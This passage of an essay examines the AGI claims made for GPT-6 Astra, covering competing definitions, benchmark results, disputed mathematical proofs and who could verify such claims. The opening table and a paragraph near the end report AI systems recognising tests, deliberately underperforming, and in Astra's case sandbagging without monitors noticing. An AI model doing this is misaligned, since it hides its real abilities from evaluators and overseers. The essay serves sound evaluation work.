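| Refusal | The system declines tasks instead of getting them wrong | Count refusals separately and test a less restricted version |
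| Unsuitable format | Rejected answers contain correct solutions | Read rejected answers and try another format |
| Recognition of the test | The system mentions being tested, or behaves differently in realistic work | Put the same problem in a test and in ordinary work |
| Deliberate underperformance | The score is far below chance, or easy tasks fail while harder ones succeed | Give a little extra training and look for a sudden large gain |

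## Reaching a verdict: the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide for themselves, and OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

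Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia supplied the chips OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had commercial reasons to say this whether or not it was true, so his statement is hardly evidence.

### What the two claims left open

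Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society. The Next Web says Brockman was using one of OpenAI's phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase sounds intuitive until you try to measure it. It leaves open which humans are meant, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools. A written test plan would have to settle these points before the first probe.

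Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that either Astra or the model just before or after it would cross most people's threshold. No test of Astra could refute that, because the next model might still cross the threshold.

Huang's standard for AGI has varied by occasion. In March, Fortune (2026) reports, he accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's idea of defining it by a billion-dollar business. In August, according to the technology site TechSpot, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. An AI that is general only for certain tasks isn't general in any sense researchers use.

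### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared the public evidence on Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. Some tests had direct results, most importantly ARC-AGI-3. The society also lists OpenAI's own figures, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

For other tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from their knowledge of how they built it. Taken literally, this requirement is easy for a language model to meet, because its developers can seldom trace how it arrived at a particular sentence.

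An earlier model's results can be a reasonable guide to a later model's performance on tests of ability. If GPT-5 could solve a type of equation, Astra probably can too. Earlier results are a poor guide to the imitation game, because performance there depends so much on how the model converses.

The society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on the remaining dimensions. Its list of proposed tests includes the Robot Student Test, in which a machine takes a university degree alongside human students; the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where examiners make up tasks from whatever objects are in the room; and Wozniak's coffee test, which Astra can't take without a robot. The Piaget-MacGyver Room would be the most useful of these, because a developer can't prepare for it and a simulated version would not need a robot. A large part of the claim remains untested, though the missing results don't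 count against Astra.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two days after Huang's post, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system, though many readers must have taken the announcement as support for the claims about Astra. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the internal model had been in training since late August and was significantly better at mathematics than Astra. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 copies of it at once for about 88 hours.

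A result by one system is weak evidence about another, even when the same company made both. The proof shows that OpenAI's methods can produce a very strong mathematical system, but not that Astra is one or that either system can do anything else.

Astra's role was to help translate the proof into Lean, so that a program could check it. That translation is now disputed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Astra found the second one while it was supposed to be translating the first, it contributed more than OpenAI first said, but nobody has established this.

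In early November, the solution seemed likely to be correct, although the published explanation didn't match it. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, but The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models.

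### Four definitions applied to Astra

The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra has moved towards this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can carry out business processes across several programs. In independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis, it did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, Live Science reports. None of these results compares Astra with paid workers, so they can't show that it outperforms people. But they do give good reason to doubt that it can do most jobs unsupervised.

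Astra has the strongest case for AGI under ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. It learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. Nothing in the record directly contradicts the claim that Astra meets this definition, unless efficiency includes the cost of computing. Evidence is still missing on whether Astra can learn any skill this efficiently and whether it saw some of the games in training. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

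Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, Astra needs full marks in all ten areas, so one clear weakness would disqualify it. The most likely one is storing new long-term memories. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to them. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a workaround. Even if they accepted the notes, Astra would still need full marks in every other area, including perception, and its results on long documents make that unlikely. However, nobody has published a full set of scores for Astra.

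Astra does best under the *Levels of AGI* scheme. It is far above the median adult in mathematics and programming, and its results on the games suggest it can learn new skills. A headline by the research firm Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, apparently alludes to the scheme's "Competent" grade. But the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to use, so supporters and critics could each choose tasks that support their own verdict on whether Astra qualifies.

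### Combining the results

To combine the evidence, an examiner has to pick one claim. The one in the example test plan is that the system can do, or quickly learn, the computer-based tasks that most adults can. Suppose the examiner gives this claim a 10% chance before seeing any results, then judges three of the results as follows. The percentages are rough guesses, and another examiner would choose different ones.

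| Result for Astra | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the median player's move count on nearly all ARC-AGI-3 levels | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Proves or disproves two open conjectures in a controlled test | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Completes fewer than half of a set of personal errands in all three runs | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |

If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 8 × 2 × 1/3, or about 5.3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of about 5.3 to 9, a probability of 37%. The calculation leaves out the Navier–Stokes proof and Huang's post because their ratios are close to 1.

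The answer depends heavily on two facts the public doesn't have. If Astra practised on a large number of similar games, a narrow system might do as well 40% of the time instead of 10%. The first ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the final probability from 37% to 13%. No group of people has attempted the errands under the same conditions. If ordinary adults were as unreliable as Astra, the last ratio would rise to about 1 and the probability to 64%. An examiner could learn more by answering these two questions than by running another mathematics test.

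### The case that current systems already qualify

In early 2026, before Astra existed, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in a Nature comment that language models already had general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test trials with Jones.) They say we shouldn't require perfection or universal knowledge of machines, since we don't require it of people before calling them intelligent. They add that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do, since we can't look inside their heads.

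The first point is sound, and it answers any objection based on a single embarrassing mistake. The second is weaker because, unlike with a person, we can't infer a jagged system's unseen abilities from the ones we have seen. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar objection. Chen and his co-authors could now point to Astra's games, which answer that objection better than any model's results could when they wrote.

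### The case against

According to Forrester, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is also concerned about robustness, because outsiders had seen impressive results but didn't know how dependably Astra would repeat them in ordinary use.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but in September he referred people to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is fair for the prize-winning books and Nobel-level discoveries, which hardly any human could produce. It doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about Huang, who never set any criteria for AGI. The worry about robustness has lost some of its force since then, because a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was fairly consistent on elementary questions, though the errands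 suggest that longer work is still a problem.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. But almost any adult has such gaps too, so the verdict should depend on how many Astra has and whether they affect work that people would want to give it.

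Johnson goes further and says that AGI has no definition stable enough for anyone to judge whether Astra has reached it. If she is right, nobody can conclude that Astra falls short either. Her argument is strong against an unqualified announcement like Huang's, but much weaker against an examiner who names one definition and reports the result only for that definition.

### Later models and larger claims

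Since September the claims have grown faster than the evidence for generality. In November Sam Altman was reported as saying that AI is now mostly smarter than the best scientists, but Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that he gave no concrete evidence. Only weeks before Astra's release, he had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

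On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Elon Musk responded by saying superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says he chose the approach himself and Claude supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof would be an extraordinary achievement, but it again covers only one subject, and an expert set the direction.

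Reports differ on how far others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. The other article says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a Navier–Stokes paper that day, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's result, because it concerns a fluid with no outside force acting on it and OpenAI's proof involved such a force.

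Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere without help despite billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training. Chollet's definition accounts for both points because it counts prior knowledge as well as practice.

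The most careful of the later verdicts came from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that can match the majority of human experts in most intellectual work done on a computer. He sets Fable varied challenges, such as turning a tiny keyboard into a game console and planning a business. His verdict is "almost". He chose the tasks and judged the results himself, knowing which system had produced them, so this is one expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but readers can at least see what would change his mind.

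### Who could judge

A developer can test its own system more thoroughly than anyone else because it knows the training data, can run the model without restrictions and can read all the logs. But it also has the most to gain from a favorable result. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion when Astra came out, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's launch figures show how a developer's choices can affect reported scores. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the live site gave it as 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of several settings. That is a more innocent explanation than the one critics saw, which was that tests had been rerun to get a better number. The switch made little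 difference here, but it could matter a great deal on a test where scores vary more between settings. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

Outside testers have less reason to favour a particular verdict, and they can keep their questions private. However, they usually can't see the training data, the model's full reasoning or the results a developer chose not to publish. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also found that in adversarial tests Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose without the monitors catching it. When Astra scores low, an outside tester may therefore be unable to tell whether it lacked the ability or withheld it.

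For six months there was a formal arrangement for judging an AGI claim. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). A lot of money depended on the panel's decision, because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. The announcement didn't name the experts or describe a test. Because the panel would act only after a declaration, it could reject a false claim but couldn't identify an AGI that OpenAI had overlooked or chosen not to disclose.

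The two companies confirmed the arrangement in February 2026 but dropped it when they amended their agreement on 27 April, according to Willison's history (2026). So there was no panel to check Brockman's statement when he made it in September. Even under the old agreement, a personal opinion given at a press briefing might not have counted as a declaration.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much closer access than a visiting tester gets. The promise was about safety, and these evaluators may never be asked whether a system is generally intelligent, but their access could be just as useful for answering that question. They could count how many times a test was run before the company published a score, compare the released model with internal ones, and record how much help people gave. If OpenAI let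 them search Astra's training data for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, they could also settle whether the 37% in the example should be 13%. They couldn't decide which definition of general intelligence is right, and a company that controls their access or publications could still limit what the public learns.
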